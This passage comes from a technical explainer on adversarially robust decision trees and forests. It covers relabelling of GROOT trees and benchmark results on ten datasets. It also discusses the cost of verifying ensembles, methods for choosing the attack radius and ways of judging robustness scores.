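GROOT's leaf labels can be wrong because it grows each branch with only some of the points an attacker could send there. In the earlier example, it kept a class 0 point at (0.55, 0.10) on the right of the first split, although an attacker could push it into a left-hand leaf that predicts class 1. Suppose three class 0 points lie at that spot, and the left-hand leaf holds a single training point of class 1, which no attack can move out.

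If no other points can reach the leaf, relabelling sets aside the single class 1 point and changes the leaf to class 0. The splits stay the same, but the tree now gets three of these four points right under attack instead of one.

Relabelling can only do this if the splits are good enough, which is why it could not fix CART's tree on the five points a to e.

### What the combination scored

*Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* tests the combination on the same ten datasets and radii. The table gives adversarial accuracy after relabelling, with the change from the original GROOT labels in brackets. The third column shows a slower method that uses relabelling to choose the splits.

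| Dataset | Relabelled GROOT tree | Tree with relabelling as split score | Relabelled GROOT forest | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote-authentication | 82.4% (+3.0) | 81.1% | 86.2% (+1.1) | 56% |
| Breast-cancer | 92.2% (+1.0) | 92.5% | 95.2% (+0.6) | 65% |
| Breast-cancer-diagnostic | 84.7% (+1.2) | 85.1% | 84.7% (+4.2) | 63% |
| Connectionist-bench-sonar | 60.6% (+0.5) | 58.2% | 57.7% (+6.7) | 53% |
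| Ionosphere | 88.9% (−0.3) | 89.5% | 91.2% (+0.9) | 64% |
| Parkinsons | 79.0% (+4.1) | 79.5% | 82.6% (+9.8) | 75% |
| Diabetes | 71.2% (+3.5) | 71.0% | 73.0% (+2.7) | 65% |
| Qsar-biodegradation | 73.6% (+3.2) | 68.6% | 78.1% (+13.3) | 66% |
| Spectf-heart | 83.1% (0) | 76.8% | 89.4% (+0.6) | 73% |
| Wine | 61.8% (0) | timed out | 60.6% (+22.2) | 63% |
| Mean | 77.8% (+1.6) | | 79.9% (+6.2) | 64.3% |

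For single trees, the gains from relabelling and GROOT largely overlap. Compared with ordinary trees, relabelling alone adds 12 points on average and GROOT alone adds 13, but both together add only 15. In forests, relabelling alone adds about 15 points, GROOT alone about 12, and both together almost 19.

The forest results are the best evidence that robust splits and relabelling complement each other. Before relabelling, GROOT forests did worse than always predicting the majority class on four datasets: sonar, Parkinsons, Qsar-biodegradation and Wine. After relabelling, they beat that baseline on all but Wine. On Parkinsons and Qsar-biodegradation, neither method alone beat it, but the combination did so by more than 7 points.

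Wine accounts for over a third of the forests' total gain, and its scores come from only 100 test wines. Without Wine, the mean gain is still 4.4 points. Each comparison uses the same model before and after relabelling, so chance differences between training runs matter less than when comparing GROOT with CART.

In the paper's table, relabelling reduced the mean adversarial accuracy of single trees on only one dataset, Ionosphere, from 89.2% to 88.9%, or about one of the 351 samples. The paper's text says that relabelling never reduced this score. The loss doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the training data.

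In Vos and Verwer's original GROOT tests, forests were barely more robust than single trees. After relabelling, forests beat single trees on seven of the ten datasets. Vos and Verwer attribute the difference to the large radii in the original tests, at which hardly any model could improve much on a constant prediction. The change in radii can't be the whole explanation, because at the new radii forests beat single trees on only five datasets before relabelling.

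It is unclear how much the combination lowers regular accuracy, since the paper's tables give regular accuracy only for relabelled ordinary models. A model's regular accuracy can't be lower than its adversarial accuracy, so the relabelled GROOT forests must average at least 79.9% on unaltered data, compared with 81.4% for relabelled ordinary forests.

### Relabelling as a way to choose splits

Relabelling can correct a finished tree, but a learner could also use it while growing the tree. For every candidate split, the learner builds the graph that relabelling would use and finds its largest matching. The size of this matching is the number of training points that even the best labels would get wrong under attack. The learner chooses the split for which this number is smallest.

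On the five points, the matching has size 2 before any split. The fragile split x₂ ≤ 0.5 leaves it at 2, while x₁ ≤ 0.5 reduces it to 1. A second split at x₂ ≤ 0.41 reduces it to 0, so the learner finds the same fully robust tree as GROOT.

Unlike GROOT, this method considers all the training points at every split, so it always accounts for points that could fall on either side. It also directly minimises training errors under attack. However, on the nine datasets where it finished, it averaged 78.0%, against 79.5% for relabelled GROOT trees. It was slightly ahead on four of them, and most of its deficit comes from Qsar-biodegradation and Spectf-heart.

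A plausible reason is that counting errors is a poor guide to early splits. Suppose seven points of class 0 and two of class 1 are so far apart that no attack matters, and a split puts four of the class 0 points on the left and everything else on the right. Both sides still have a class 0 majority, so the best labels still get two points wrong, the matching stays at 2, and the split gains nothing by this measure. Gini impurity, however, falls from 0.35 to 0.27, because the class 1 points are now in a smaller group that a later split can divide more easily. The method is also still greedy, so it can't identify a useful first split in the XOR pattern.

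It is also very slow, because every candidate threshold needs its own matching. With 2,000 wines and 11 features, there can be up to about 22,000 thresholds at a single node. Training on 2,000 wines took more than an hour, and the run on the full Wine dataset timed out. Relabelling a GROOT tree once at the end gives similar or better results and is orders of magnitude faster.

### The cost of relabelling, training and checking

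Relabelling a single tree takes seconds, but the work grows with the number of leaves. On the Wine dataset, the forest had about 2,800 times as many leaves as the single tree, and Vos counted about 90 times as many in the boosted ensemble.

Computing an exact robustness score for a trained model also takes time. A single tree can be checked quickly. For ensembles, Gerlach and colleagues trained eight kinds of model, timed an exact check of each, and found that training time did not predict checking time. On a given dataset, the slowest model to check took about 100 times as long as the fastest.

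GROOT forests train quickly but are slow to check. Provably robust boosting trains slowly, but checking is about ten times faster than training. TREANT forests took 2,905 seconds to train on Ionosphere and up to a thousand times less to check. Ordinary boosted ensembles were among the fastest to check but also among the least robust.

GROOT usually still takes less time overall. On CIS Fraud, even a check lasting 100 times as long as GROOT's training would take about four minutes, while provably robust boosting took 47 minutes for training alone.

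Checking time matters most during tuning, when a developer has to train and check a new model for every combination of settings. Gerlach and colleagues reduced this time by checking only a small sample of the validation data. They also tried a faster approximate attack, but its results were inconsistent.

The type of ensemble only partly explains these differences, because Gerlach and colleagues tuned the depth and number of trees separately for each method, and checking time grew very steeply with both. Vos likewise attributes the slow checks of random forests to their deep trees. Relabelling merges some leaves, so it might make a forest faster to check, but neither study measured this.

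Another option is to train a model whose robustness is easy to check. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the large-spread restriction from majority-vote ensembles to boosted ones. This restriction keeps different trees' thresholds on the same feature far apart. The resulting models were about as accurate as leading unrestricted ones on public datasets. The same experiments confirmed that exact robustness checks do not scale to large ordinary ensembles.

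### Choosing the radius

A robustness score means little unless the radius ε is close to how much an attacker can change the input. Sometimes there is a natural value. For example, if a feature comes from a sensor with a known error, Vos suggests using that error as ε. In fraud detection, one can set a separate limit for each field of an application.

Attacks that ignore such limits can greatly overstate how vulnerable a model is. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes two general-purpose attacks that succeeded every time against a boosted tree ensemble. When their success rate was adjusted for how far they had moved the inputs, it fell below 1%, because the altered data were neither realistic nor valid.

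When nothing about the threat fixes the radius, Gerlach and colleagues propose deriving it from an ordinary random forest. They define the attacker's success rate as the share of accuracy lost:

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{adversarial accuracy at } \varepsilon}{\text{regular accuracy}}$$

They then look for the radius at which this is 10%:

1. Train a well-tuned ordinary forest.
2. Attack the test points exactly at a first guess for ε and calculate η.
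3. Use the result to make a better guess, raising ε if η is too low and lowering it if η is too high.
4. Repeat until η is close to 10% or the guesses stop changing. Store the smallest successful change found for each point, so that later rounds can skip points whose answer is already known.

They chose a low target because detection systems are likely to notice large changes. The procedure is repeatable and adapts to the dataset, but it measures how fragile one forest is, which may have little to do with what an attacker can change. The radius may not even suit another ordinary forest on the same data. In the later comparison of training methods, ordinary forests with newly tuned settings faced attacks at these radii:

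| Dataset | Radius found | Share of accuracy lost by the ordinary forest in the later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 | 4% |
| Wine (178 samples) | 0.05 | 11% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 10% |
| MS Malware | 0.007 | 29% |
| Adult | 0.0033 | 1% |
| CIS Fraud | 0.00015 | 87% |

The last column, calculated from median scores, should be near 10% in every row. The attack did far more damage than intended on CIS Fraud, perhaps because its success rate rises steeply around that radius.

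*TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, instead finds the radius at which attack success stops rising and uses the most common value across models and datasets, which is 0.3 for three of its six attacks. This is reasonable for comparing attacks but less suitable for comparing defences, since at such a radius there may be nothing left to defend, as on Blood-transfusion even at 0.1.

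### Judging the score

Once the radius is fixed, each score should be compared with the majority share and the matching-based limit that applies to every classifier. In Vos and Verwer's tests on Banknote-authentication at ε = 0.11, GROOT scored 64.0%. Always predicting the majority class would score about 56%, and no classifier could score more than about 67%, so GROOT achieved roughly three quarters of the possible improvement.

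Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests*, address the same ambiguity with a different measure. They point out that low adversarial accuracy can mean either a bad model or a radius that is too large for any model. Their alternative is the maximum regret of a model h:

$$\max_{z}\Big[\max_{h'} \text{acc}(h', z) - \text{acc}(h, z)\Big]$$

Here z is the dataset after the attacker has moved its points, and h′ is the best model for that altered dataset. On the five points, the regret is 80 percentage points for CART's tree, 40 for a constant prediction, and 0 for the fully robust tree. A constant prediction still has regret even when the radius is large, because the unaltered data is one of the cases considered and other models do better there.

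However, regret is harder to compute than adversarial accuracy. Żychowski and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 random perturbations and use CART to find the reference tree, so they may miss the worst case. For two classes, the majority share and the limit don't need these approximations.

The attack should be exact where possible. Some attacks try only the two ends of each feature's allowed range, and with trees this can miss a successful change in between. In the earlier eight-point example, a narrow class 1 leaf runs from 0.225 to 0.275. With ε = 0.1, the class 0 point at 0.20 can move anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30. The tree predicts class 0 at both ends, so such an attack would fail even though moving the point to 0.25 would succeed.

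An exact attack can also confirm a surprisingly good score. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested tree ensembles that detect network intrusions. At ε = 0.2, they still caught 99.7% of attacks, including those altered by a search designed for trees. The researchers had not expected this, so they solved the exact attack problem and confirmed that the ensembles were robust to the allowed changes.

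A report on a defended tree should give its regular accuracy and define adversarial accuracy. Under Gerlach and colleagues' looser definition, a tree that always predicts the same class would score 100%. However, their adversarial accuracy results never exceed regular accuracy, so they probably used the usual definition.

The relabelled GROOT forests on Qsar-biodegradation meet most of these standards. Their 78.1% adversarial accuracy was measured with an exact attack and is about 12 points above the majority class's share of the data. But the results do not include the forests' regular accuracy or the limit on adversarial accuracy for that dataset at ε = 0.05, so we cannot tell how much the defence reduced regular accuracy or how much more robust a classifier could be.
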